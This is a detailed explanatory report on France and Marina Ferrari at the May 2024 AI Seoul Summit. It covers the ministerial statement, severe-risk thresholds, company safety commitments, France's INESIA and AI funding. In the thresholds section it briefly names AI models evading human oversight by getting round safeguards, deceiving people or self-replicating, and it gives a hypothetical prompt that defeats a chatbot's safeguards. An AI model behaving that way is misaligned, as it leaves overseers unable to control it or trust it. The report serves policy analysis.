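# Marina Ferrari and France at the AI Seoul Summit ministers' session, May 2024

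## The Seoul ministers' session and who represented France

The AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024, was the second in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The third, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. Participants at Bletchley had wanted a summit every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Seoul was the smaller event from the start, and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT called it a "mini virtual summit" in *MSIT announces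 the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023).

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries, including France, and a representative of the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. This is a non-binding text on AI safety, innovation and "inclusivity", which the summit used to mean widely sharing AI's benefits and a say in its governance. Marina Ferrari was France's Secretary of State for Digital Affairs at the time, but she almost certainly did not attend the session in Seoul, because she was on stage at a technology fair in Paris that morning. The published accounts of the session do not name France's delegate.

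### The two days in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK chaired an online meeting of heads of state and government on 21 May. Some of the leaders and a few company heads were scheduled to report on what they had done since Bletchley. Ten countries, including France, and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration at this session. Digital ministers then met in person on 22 May. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as the priorities for both days. Innovation and inclusivity were new to the summit series, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that they diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive.

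Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, and Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT, co-chaired the ministers' session at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) divides the session into two discussions.

The first discussion was on "action to strengthen AI safety". Countries with AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, were to present the institutes' work. Participants would also discuss the interim International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of what frontier models might do and how to limit the harm, and agree on the next steps towards a final version for the summit in France. The second discussion, "approach for sustainability and resilience", covered AI's energy demand, its effects on the environment and jobs, mass-produced disinformation,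 and bias. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same place on the same day, with mostly the same people.

### Ferrari's post and its limits

Ferrari, a member of the centrist Democratic Movement (MoDem), became secretary of state in February 2024, a little over three months before the session. She left in September, when Michel Barnier's government replaced Gabriel Attal's. She had previously been a politician in Savoie, in the French Alps. Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Marina Ferrari*, lists her as a vice-president of the department from 2015 to 2021, then as a member of the National Assembly and secretary of its finance committee.

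Ferrari was a secretary of state, a junior minister in the French system. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation* (2024) gives her full title, which attached her to the minister for the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty, then Bruno Le Maire. Her brief was wide. The *Compte rendu* records a hearing on 13 March 2024, which the Assembly's culture and education committee linked to a national consultation on the news media. On 7 May she answered deputies for the government on the national digital security strategy, as the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 7 mai 2024* (2024) records. Later that month she was working with a minister from the agriculture department on support for farm-technology start-ups.

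Stanislas Guerini, minister for public-sector transformation and the civil service, was responsible for the state's own computing, however. He oversaw DINUM, the directorate that draws up the state's digital strategy. DINUM's *VivaTechnology 2024* (2024), a press release about the Paris fair, announced that Guerini would present the state's plans for AI in its own services, and added in one line that Ferrari would also attend.

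The more important exception was the presidency. Emmanuel Macron announced the acceleration of the national AI strategy himself and took part in the leaders' session for France. His special envoy for the Paris summit was Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot* lists her in the Office of the President. The Élysée led on AI diplomacy, and Ferrari held a junior post in a different ministry.

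### Who was in the room

France had a delegation in Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which covers the whole summit, lists France among 20 governments and the French AI company Mistral among the firms. For the ministers' session on 22 May, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists France among 19 governments present, along with the European Commission and the United Nations. A Korean press report, Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, also mentions France and gives the same total of 21 delegations. An earlier Asia Business Daily article, *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, omits France from its list of attending countries, but it also omits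 the United States, so the omission is weak evidence that France was absent.

All of these sources name the country but not its representative. The AI Seoul Summit's joint text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is no more specific. It opens with "We, the Ministers of" and a list of countries, but that is a diplomatic formula, and not everyone at the session was a minister of cabinet rank. Japan sent Nishida Shoji, a parliamentary vice-minister, who held a bilateral meeting with Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry. A Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology*, describes "ministers and officials" taking part in the discussions. The word "France" on a list would fit an ambassador, a presidential envoy or a civil servant as well as it would a secretary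 of state.

The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, quotes only the host countries' ministers, Donelan and Lee. It does not mention Ferrari or the ministers of the other 24 signatory countries, so her absence from it is little reason to think she stayed away.

Japan's account is a more useful comparison because it describes what a delegate did. Nishida said in the safety discussion that Japan's AI safety institute, then three months old, would work with partners on a common standard for assessing AI risks. He also reported progress on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started in the G7 to agree international rules for AI. There is no known text of a speech by Ferrari at Seoul, or summary of what France's delegate said there.

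Nor does France's signature settle the matter. Eight of the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement are missing from the UK's list of participating governments. China is on that list and, according to the closing release, took part in person and joined the discussions on safety. It did not sign. Italy falls somewhere between. It appears on the UK's list, and it had joined the leaders' session the day before, but Japan's list for 22 May does not include it. (Japan's heading is "main participants", so the list may be incomplete.)

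| Country | On the UK government's list for the summit | On the Japanese ministry's list for 22 May | Signed the ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and 17 others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | No | No | Yes |

The eight governments in the last row presumably agreed to the statement from their capitals. A French minister could have done the same, regardless of who represented France in Seoul. Some reports don't clearly separate attending the session from agreeing to the statement. According to a photo caption in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), representatives of 28 countries and international organizations adopted the text "at the meeting", but neither list of attendees supports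 that number. The UK's programme refers to 30 countries, apparently because it counts those taking part in the International AI Safety Report.

### Paris on 21 and 22 May

Better evidence about Ferrari comes from Paris, where the government also had a busy week. Macron joined the Seoul summit by video from the Élysée on 21 May, and a press photograph in Davies (2024), *Macron announces new investments in tech, says Paris will be 'city of AI'*, shows him at the screen. He received AI specialists at the palace the same day. The minister's diary at the French Ministry of Culture lists the gathering at 18:00, and TEGNA (2024), in a description of video footage, mentions round tables with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Macron told his guests that this was a moment of "strategic awakening" and that the city of lights would become the city of artificial intelligence.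 He also announced new public money for AI.

*France 2030* (2024), a French government release from the following day, describes the reception as an event on the margins of VivaTech, a large annual technology fair in Paris. The 2024 fair ran from 22 to 25 May, opening on the day the ministers met in Seoul.

Ferrari spoke at the opening of VivaTech. The fair's video *Opening & Welcome*, which has an automatic transcript, shows her on stage with its co-chairs, Maurice Lévy and Pierre Louette, telling the audience that she was honoured to be with them "this morning". The recording is undated, but she refers to measures that Macron had announced "just yesterday", and he announced them on 21 May, which would put her speech on 22 May. Lévy seems to place the Élysée event on the same day as the opening, but the culture minister's diary and the dates of the fair both support Ferrari's version. Seoul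 is seven hours ahead of Paris in May and the flight takes about half a day, so nobody could have attended both events in person. She could in theory have joined the ministers by video, but the UK had planned an in-person meeting and no account mentions a French minister doing so.

Other documents also place Ferrari at VivaTech that week. VivaTech's closing release lists her among the members of government who took part. The French Ministry of Agriculture (2024) reported on 24 May that she and Agnès Pannier-Runacher, a minister delegate at the ministry, had brought farm-technology companies and investors together there.

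The speech is therefore the closest thing to a statement by Ferrari on AI from the day of the ministers' session. She spoke to founders, investors and large technology companies, and spent much of the speech defending Macron's economic record, citing simpler rules, lower taxes, more than 25,000 start-ups and 32 "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars). She called for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, explaining that this meant being able "to make our own fundamental choices" about the technology that people use, not closing the door of France or of Europe.

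She then compared AI to printing and electrification. She said a commission Macron had set up thought AI could raise French productivity growth by more than one percentage point a year. To get there, the country had to invest more and train users, employees and citizens. She said the national strategy now had three parts: AI in "deep tech" (companies built on scientific research), training and attracting talented people, and uses of AI open to everyone.

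In her welcome speech at the trade fair, Ferrari discussed risk mainly in terms of public anxiety. She said she could understand that AI might be "scary" for citizens, and answered with a joke about natural human stupidity, which she credited to Albert Einstein. "So don't be afraid", she told the hall. Meanwhile, the ministers' text in Seoul committed her government to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as AI assistance with chemical or biological weapons. A welcome speech is not the place for a safety policy, so it would be unfair to make much of the contrast, but nothing in the speech counts as a French contribution to the safety discussion.

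She spoke briefly about regulation, and a little more firmly. "Between innovation and regulation, we want both", she told the audience, adding that innovation should not be "squeezed". She then praised Japan, the fair's guest country that year, for helping to draft the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI. Nishida was promoting the Hiroshima process in Seoul that day.

Ferrari did not mention Seoul. She referred to the summit series only once, saying she was sure that the days at VivaTech would give the French government ideas for preparing the next meeting, in Paris in February.

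## Safety commitments at Seoul and what they asked of France

The AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement, which France agreed to on 22 May, covers safety in six numbered paragraphs and again in a closing part called "Way forward". Most sentences record what ministers recognised, a few contain plans, and others leave a task to the companies that build AI. The table sorts them, following the official text.

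| Paragraph | What ministers recognised | What they intended to do | What they left to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | AI risks of every kind need guarding against, from current and future systems | Nothing specific | To assess, prevent and remedy harm, and to be open about it ("all relevant actors") |
| 1.2 | Governments have a role in managing the risks of frontier AI, promoting outside evaluations and identifying severe-risk thresholds | Nothing specific | To be partners in identifying thresholds |
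| 1.3 | Help with chemical or biological weapons could be a severe risk | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| 1.4 | Evading human oversight could be a severe risk, and more data is needed | Nothing specific | To put safeguards in place, working with governments |
| 1.5 | Dialogue with developers matters | Nothing specific | A "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems |
| 1.6 | AI safety institutes have a "unique role" | To share good practice and test data "as appropriate", and work together on testing guidelines | Nothing specific |
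| Way forward | Research has to lead to practical measures | To identify thresholds, define dangerous capabilities and support further scientific reports | To take part in the work on thresholds |

In their statement, ministers set out actual plans in only two places, paragraph 1.6 and the "Way forward". They used the word "committed" four times, each time about innovation or inclusivity rather than safety.

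Paragraph 1.2 was probably the most demanding for France. Ministers recognised an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, where those models could pose severe risks. France was one of the few among the 27 countries with a frontier developer, Mistral. In a press release on the day of the ministers' session, the French government claimed that the most powerful current models had come out of French training or development, naming Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The claim overstated France's role by leaving out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it made it hard for the government to argue that France had no models to evaluate.

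### Severe-risk thresholds

A severe-risk threshold is the point at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Assessors have to judge how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, so even a well-protected model can be over the threshold. The ministers specified no consequence for crossing it, though the definition implies that such a model needs safeguards that work.

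They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose a severe risk. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats textbook information. They did not mention nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, but the wording does not exclude them.

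The other is the ability to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human permission. Here the ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity", so assessors would have to consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

A hypothetical case with invented figures shows how safeguards can affect whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose governments decide that a model crosses the threshold for chemical weapons if people with no training in chemistry can use it to complete half the steps in planning an attack. With a search engine alone, they complete 10%. Testers give untrained volunteers a new chatbot with its safeguards off, and they complete 60%. The company then turns the safeguards on, so that the chatbot refuses dangerous questions and a second program blocks any dangerous answers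 that get through. The volunteers now complete 12%. A month later, someone publishes a prompt that defeats both safeguards, and the figure rises to 55%.

Under the ministers' wording, this chatbot is over the threshold in all three tests, because the threshold depends on what the model could do without safeguards. If it depended on the remaining risk to the public, the model would be over it in the first test, under it in the second and over it again in the third. The ministers wanted assessors to consider the remaining risk too. Their criteria in paragraph 1.2 include safeguards and how well these withstand attack, along with foreseeable misuse and a model's "reach".

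The statement has no definition of "severe", "meaningfully" or "appropriate", and no numbers. Someone still had to do that work.

### The deadline before the French summit

The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies, civil society and academia, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. They gave no date, but the summit was a little under nine months away. Only proposals were due by then, so governments could have met the deadline without agreeing on any thresholds.

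Ministers also looked forward to the final International AI Safety Report before the summit, and the companies had promised to publish details of their own thresholds at about the same time. As host, France would set the agenda and send the invitations, so it had more say than any other signatory over whether governments would discuss the results, though the statement did not put it in charge of any of this work.

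In its closing press release, the UK government made the agreement sound firmer than it was, saying that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written that they planned to identify thresholds, but had not promised that every country would adopt the same ones.

The statement was also non-binding, so governments would have faced no penalty for doing nothing. The ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, but France was already bound by all three.

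The biggest weakness was probably that the ministers did not name a body to draft the proposals or make anyone responsible for calling the first meeting. There was no working group, lead country, budget or interim date.

Five days before the ministers met, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, had asked for something more definite in its *Déclaration à l’approche du sommet de Séoul sur la sécurité de l’IA* (Bello, 2024). It mainly recommended that AI safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, which could eventually lead to an international AI agency. The non-profit also wanted binding safety rules compatible between countries, jointly developed risk thresholds, and external evaluations of advanced models. Several phrases in the declaration are so close to the Seoul texts that Bello had probably seen a draft.

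The governments took up the work on thresholds and the external evaluations, but with a narrower scope. Bello had wanted each country to evaluate advanced models developed or used there, which in France would have included ChatGPT, but the ministers mentioned only models developed in their own countries. They did not take up the coordinator or the binding rules.

France was going to have binding rules anyway under the EU's AI Act, which the institute had welcomed. That is a reasonable answer for France, but not for most of the other signatories.

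### What the companies promised

On 21 May, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Mistral AI was the only French company among them. MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China’s Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories* (2024), a summary of the official release, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* both name it. More organisations joined later, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a page last updated three days before the Paris summit.

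The commitments are more specific than anything in the ministers' safety paragraphs. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider the risks "intolerable" unless mitigated, and would explain how it planned to stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. In the hypothetical case above, the company could not release the chatbot unprotected, and would presumably have to act once the prompt was public.

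Mistral made this promise on its own account. The French government had no formal part in it and gained no power to enforce it.

Freshfields noted that some observers criticised the commitments for being voluntary. The firm replied that voluntary commitments have long been a tool of governance, especially for new technologies, and that these had signatories from both the United States and China. That reach is a good point in their favour, but it does not answer the underlying complaint that companies face no consequences for breaking them.

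A second problem is that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Computer Weekly that it was "vital to get international agreement on the 'red lines'". Donelan gave a partial answer in the UK government's release, saying that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe. But that depended on the ministers' plan, which nobody was assigned to carry out.

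Computer Weekly also found that the ministerial statement "lacked specificity", but gave the ministers credit for affirming international law. That affirmation added little, since the treaties already existed.

Freshfields also cautioned that the governments behind most of the Seoul texts were generally Western-allied democracies. This description fits the ten-country Seoul Declaration better than the ministerial statement, whose signatories include India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China signed neither, so its companies' voluntary promises were the only Chinese commitments from the summit.

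### France's testing capacity and INESIA

France also adopted a statement of intent on AI safety science, which leaders annexed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024) sets out their shared "ambition to develop an international network" for this research. Steps towards it "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together.

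In the declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". This wording did not require anyone to set up a safety institute, which suited France, as it had none. In January, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had argued for a French AI authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024).

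France instead had two established public bodies. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, had agreed in February to partner with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The UK Government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) presented this as bringing France into a growing network for safety testing.

The other body was LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which had been evaluating AI since 2008. On 14 May it opened LEIA Immersion, a facility for testing robots in simulated surroundings such as hospitals and vineyards. In DirectIndustry e-Magazine's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024), Stéphane Jourdain, an LNE division head, said that clients came voluntarily, mostly to find out whether a product worked, and that LNE could not insist on testing its safety. The laboratory had certified companies' development processes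 since 2021, but a certificate did not mean that the AI was effective, safe or ethical. LNE was still assembling a team for generative AI, and Jourdain did not describe any test for either of the capabilities that worried the ministers in Seoul.

Macron had just promised more when he announced a national AI evaluation centre at the Élysée on 21 May. He wanted it to be one of the largest in the world and, according to DirectIndustry e-Magazine, to host a branch of the European Commission's AI Office and have links with the British and American safety institutes.

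LNE and Inria then signed an agreement to set up the centre. Marina Ferrari attended the signing, according to LNE's *AI* (2024), an announcement dated 23 May. The date of the signing is less certain. Jourdain told his interviewer that Macron had spoken "yesterday" and that the two bodies had signed "this morning", which suggests 22 May, but Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists the partnership under June. If Jourdain's account is right, Ferrari was at the signing in Paris on the day of the ministers' session.

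The agreement had three aims. The first, which is close to the Seoul agenda, was to research security risks and methods for evaluating general-purpose models. The second was to provide tests for companies and public bodies, with priority for systems under the AI Act. The third was to run a regular international campaign measuring how well general-purpose models perform. Jourdain expected the two bodies to have a structure in place by the summer and some progress to show at the February summit.

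France did not launch its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) until 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. Clara Chappaz, who held the digital brief after Ferrari, inaugurated it. The institute brings together LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead it. Its tasks are to evaluate how reliable and capable models are, secure advanced models, and support regulation.

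INESIA was more modest than the "profoundly new place" that Macron had described in May. It has no legal personality, and its launch created no new entity, as Fabien Le Voyer, the head of Inria's AI programme, acknowledged in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). He called it France's contribution to the network of AI safety institutes, with the "major difference" that it works within the AI Act and covers many kinds of AI system besides the most advanced. In INESIA's early work, Inria contributed to a report on AI and cybersecurity and was preparing a ranking of how well models perform in French, based partly on questions from the baccalauréat.

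De Giovanni (2025) concluded in *The AI Race*, a law firm's commentary, that France had fulfilled its Seoul commitments by opening the institute and co-chairing the Paris summit. This is generous, because France had not promised an institute at Seoul, and opening one did not produce the proposals on thresholds. The institute did give the other countries' institutes an official French partner, as envisaged in the statement of intent.

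Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems in autumn 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that the national institute issued its first publications on 7 December. It described France as far behind the United States and China in building models but trying to gain influence in AI safety.

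## Innovation and inclusion in the Seoul text and in Ferrari's statements

The ministers at Seoul made firmer commitments on innovation and inclusivity than on safety, and Ferrari's public statements had a similar balance. Between March and June 2024 she talked a good deal about building and using AI in France, and very little about what the most advanced models might do.

### What the ministers meant by the two words

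The AI Seoul Summit statement does not define innovation, but ministers used the word for building an AI industry and for getting AI into use in government and ordinary business. They saw governments as responsible for funding research, training workers and considering the legal framework, including the rules on personal data, copyright and other intellectual property.

The ministers' firmest promise was to help small and medium-sized firms, start-ups, universities "and even individuals" obtain "AI-related resources", and to make more of these available to researchers. They did not specify the resources. Computing power, data and trained models are usually the scarce ones, and a government could claim to have kept the promise by subsidising any of them. The ministers added that all this should respect intellectual property rights, which constrains start-ups because much of the data they would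 like to use belongs to someone else.

The ministers were vaguer about how AI would be used. They recognised that it could benefit administration, welfare, education and healthcare, for example through accessible digital services and automated procedures. They also intended to support its adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance, to raise productivity and reduce the burden on employees.

On energy, the ministers addressed companies rather than themselves. They encouraged developers and deployers to consider their energy and resource consumption, and companies to use low-power chips and run environmentally friendly data centres. They set no target and did not require any reporting.

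The text covers more topics under inclusivity. Ministers wanted countries and people, including vulnerable groups, to share AI's benefits equitably, and they wanted AI systems to reflect different cultures and languages. They committed to AI education that would help bridge digital divides "between and within countries", and to promoting AI for problems such as climate change and global health. The text mentions developing countries twice, first as partners in research and training and then as participants in discussions about governance.

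Inclusivity in the text is therefore mostly international. A government that taught only its own citizens to use AI could fairly claim to be carrying out part of the education paragraph, but none of the rest.

### Mistral, open source and Microsoft

At the end of February, Microsoft invested €15 million in the French company Mistral and announced that it would offer Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service. This was awkward for the French government, which had lobbied for looser European rules on AI. A finance ministry official denied that the lobbying had been on Microsoft's behalf, according to Reuters' *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

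Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's party, asked Ferrari in the National Assembly what she thought of the deal and of Mistral's "renunciation" of open source, the practice of publishing software or models for others to use and modify. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), published on 6 March, records the exchange. Ferrari did not accept that Mistral had renounced open source, saying it had combined open-source and commercial products from the beginning. She thought people should be glad that such a young French company could form a partnership with Microsoft, and called the deal good news for the French and European technology sector.

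She also noted that Mistral planned to sell through many channels. In her view, this would give Europe a presence in large models, reduce the risk of economic concentration, and benefit European cultures and the French language.

The argument about concentration is the weaker part of her answer. Having another strong developer in Mistral makes the market for models less concentrated, but selling Mistral's models through Azure brings more business to Microsoft, one of the largest American cloud companies. *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, published by the Paris think tank IRIS, was much more pessimistic. It acknowledged that the agreement confirmed Mistral's technical success, but concluded that for the time being the agreement was "burying the dream of an open-source, independent AI in Europe".

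By July 2026 Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in expanding Mistral's European infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft invests billions in European AI expansion of Mistral* (2026). Azure customers would be able to use Mistral's data centres in France as an alternative to infrastructure entirely under American control. Ferrari could cite the investment as evidence of a French company's growth, while her critics could point out that the money came from Microsoft.

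Mistral came up again on 13 March, at her first committee hearing. Maxime Minot, of the conservative party Les Républicains, accused France of weakening the EU's AI Act and then trying to assemble a blocking minority against it. Citing the press, he said the purpose was to protect Mistral in the name of open source, while the company was negotiating to sell a closed model with Microsoft. He asked exactly what public funding Mistral had received.

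Ferrari objected to his language, which included "a deceitful posture". She said France had supported openness because it helped European developers benefit from a community and from open data, and that France would continue to support it. She said she would not advocate for one company, but that when a French firm was among the top three in the world, people should be pleased rather than "hit it". She did not answer the question about public funding.

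### The hearing on 13 March

Most of the hearing was about platforms, disinformation and copyright. The European Parliament had adopted the AI Act that day, and the government's AI commission had delivered its report that morning.

Ferrari said that generative AI was making fake news spread virally and that the government had to counter it. She described foreign propaganda and interference as an insidious threat to democracy and expected the coming election period to make it worse. She thought the AI Act would help because it would require AI-generated content to be identifiable.

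Géraldine Bannier, a deputy from Ferrari's own party, asked how that would work, since anyone could copy an article into a new document without its watermark. Ferrari largely conceded the point, saying that people could break visible marks or duplicate content without them. She said newer cryptographic methods tie the mark to an image's pixels or to the sound itself, but that they were proprietary and there was "pressing" work to do on a common standard. That answer makes sense for images and audio, but Bannier had asked about text, which has no pixels to mark.

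On copyright, Ferrari's position was close to the Seoul text, though she gave more detail. She told the committee that many models ran on American data, and that getting French and European models to work on French and European data was a major cultural issue for France and Europe. She wanted some kind of marketplace, preferably organised at European level, where rights holders would be paid fairly, but she could not yet say what the terms would be.

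Ferrari was further from the Seoul text on energy. The ministers asked companies to use less of it, while she talked more about having enough. She acknowledged that AI's supercomputers needed a lot of energy and that technologies then being introduced could improve matters greatly, but said nuclear power would allow France to meet the demand. The week before, she had listed low-carbon electricity among France's advantages in the AI race. The two positions are compatible, and France's electricity makes hers more reasonable than it would be in a country that burns coal.

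She expected generative AI to have its greatest impact in health and justice. Developers needed health data to improve their models, and she wanted them to have easier access to it, though she understood why people were worried. Any data made available would have to stay in a "sovereign cloud" that met a French security standard she considered safer than those of other European countries.

On 4 April, at an event run by the start-up association France Digitale, Ferrari and two colleagues launched a call for projects to encourage the use of generative AI across the economy, according to a French government announcement that day. On 14 May she told a debate on digital sovereignty, "We will not choose between regulation and innovation", a position no signatory of the Seoul statement would have disagreed with. Acteurs publics' *Les agents publics face à la vague de l'IA* (2024) printed the line,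 and she used a version of it at VivaTech on 22 May.

### The money announced on 21 and 22 May

When Macron received AI specialists at the Élysée on 21 May, he reaffirmed that AI was a strategic priority and gave its funding as nearly €2.5 billion. The sum comes from France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan, and appears to be the plan's total for AI rather than new spending. At least one measure that the French government presented as new in its 22 May release was not very new, since the call for projects on generative AI in the economy has almost the same title as the one Ferrari had launched seven weeks earlier.

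The largest item with a breakdown was €360 million for nine "AI clusters", university centres for research and training. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, led by Université PSL in Paris, received the most, €75 million. The clusters in Grenoble and at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris received €70 million each. Sorbonne University's cluster received €35 million and the University of Lorraine's €30 million. Paris-Saclay, Toulouse, Côte d'Azur and Rennes received €20 million each. In total, the four clusters in the Paris region received €200 million and the other five €160 million.

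Some of these grants were smaller than the universities had hoped. AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024), a survey of the nine winners, reported that Grenoble had asked for nearly €100 million and would receive its €70 million over five years. The Côte d'Azur cluster would have to rework its finances. Lyon had applied separately and got nothing. The international committee could ask applicants to resize their projects before it decided, according to *France2030 AMI IA Cluster Compte rendu*, the national research agency's account of the selection.

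The release also matches several parts of the Seoul text. Eight more projects would test "frugal" AI, which uses few resources, in local schemes for the green transition. The release lists a call to strengthen cloud services, a planned call for culture and the media that would respect copyright, and a programme for evaluating advanced AI. France had most of this under way before the ministers met, so it is better evidence of the government's existing aims than of Seoul's influence.

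In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, published on 29 May, Ferrari told deputies that the nine clusters would receive an extra €400 million. Euronews' *Macron announces new investments in tech* (2024) and Brussels Signal's *Macron pledges to make France the leader in AI* (2024) had reported the same figure when covering the president's announcement. However, the release that listed her office among its press contacts gave €360 million.

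None of these publications explains the €40 million difference, but the lower figure is almost certainly right. The nine grants add up to exactly €360 million, and the government was still using that figure a year later in the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). It also fits the release's total of €560 million for AI research and training, which equals €360 million for the clusters plus the €200 million set aside for a separate skills programme. Ferrari and the press were probably using a rounded number.

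The clusters may once have expected more than either figure. The economy ministry put France 2030's spending on AI skills at €700 million in a written reply to a deputy, published on 16 April. Subtracting the same €200 million leaves €500 million, apparently for the clusters. The reply is in the Assemblée nationale's *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*.

### Inclusion through AI

On 29 May, Ferrari answered a friendly question from Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, about the next steps in training "millions" of French people so that nobody was left behind. An opposition deputy, Aurélien Pradié, shouted that Ferrari had written the question herself.

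She began with schools, where the government had already revised the curricula for technology and media education in *collège* (lower secondary school). From the final year, at about age 14, pupils would learn about AI partly through Pix, a public platform that tests and certifies digital skills. The clusters would create new university chairs and attract researchers. For people already working, at companies of all sizes, she relied on professional organisations, private schools and the €200 million skills programme, which had by then awarded €87 million to its first 14 projects.

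She then spoke about society as a whole, calling AI "a very important vehicle for inclusion". She wanted to start discussions with local authorities about improving the AI skills of France's digital advisers, who help people struggling with computers and online services. She gave no budget or date.

Ferrari's idea of inclusion came from existing French policy on digital exclusion. In March she had told the committee that nearly 4,000 of these advisers worked around the country, and that they should teach people to manage on their own instead of only doing things for them. Inclusion also meant fibre broadband in every area and a cheaper tariff for people on low incomes. By late May she was adding AI to that policy.

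This differs from inclusivity at Seoul in two ways. First, everyone Ferrari wanted to include lived in France, and she did not mention developing countries or who should have a say in governing AI. Second, the ministers mostly treated AI as something valuable that people and countries might miss out on, so inclusion meant giving them a share, whereas Ferrari saw AI as something that could help people who were already missing out on other things.

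She did not explain on 29 May how that would work, but a week later she gave two examples: a new way for people with accessibility needs to use digital services, and instant translation. With the first, someone who cannot manage an online benefits form might be able to answer the same questions aloud. But that depends on the service being accurate and on the person having a connection and a device, which are older problems that the digital advisers were already dealing with.

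Ferrari's statements differ from the Seoul text, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The ministers also expected AI to strengthen social safety nets, and their commitment on education and digital literacy covers most of Ferrari's programme. She addressed the "within countries" part of their phrase "between and within countries". She was answering a French deputy's question about domestic policy, which was an unlikely occasion for a speech on development policy.

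Ferrari did sometimes talk about inequality between countries, but her concern was that France would be left out. In March she agreed with Clapot that the United States and China should not have AI to themselves, and she wanted models that worked on French and European data. The linguistic diversity the ministers wanted would include French, but also Yoruba and Swahili, which are spoken in two of the other signatory countries. She did not mention languages like those.

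### Trust and visible benefits

On 5 June Ferrari gave the opening speech at Adopt AI, an event organised by the consultancy Artefact. Her text is in Artefact's *Key learnings from the introduction words of Marina Ferrari* (2024). Most of it was about how AI could speed up the discovery of medicines, optimise energy production, help programmers and improve public services.

Ferrari said that AI would not spread widely unless citizens were convinced of its benefits, and that this was "a matter of trust that we must establish". She said people needed protection from misuse and harmful uses, but she believed that trust would "also be built" by showing them, concretely and in their daily lives, what AI could do for them.

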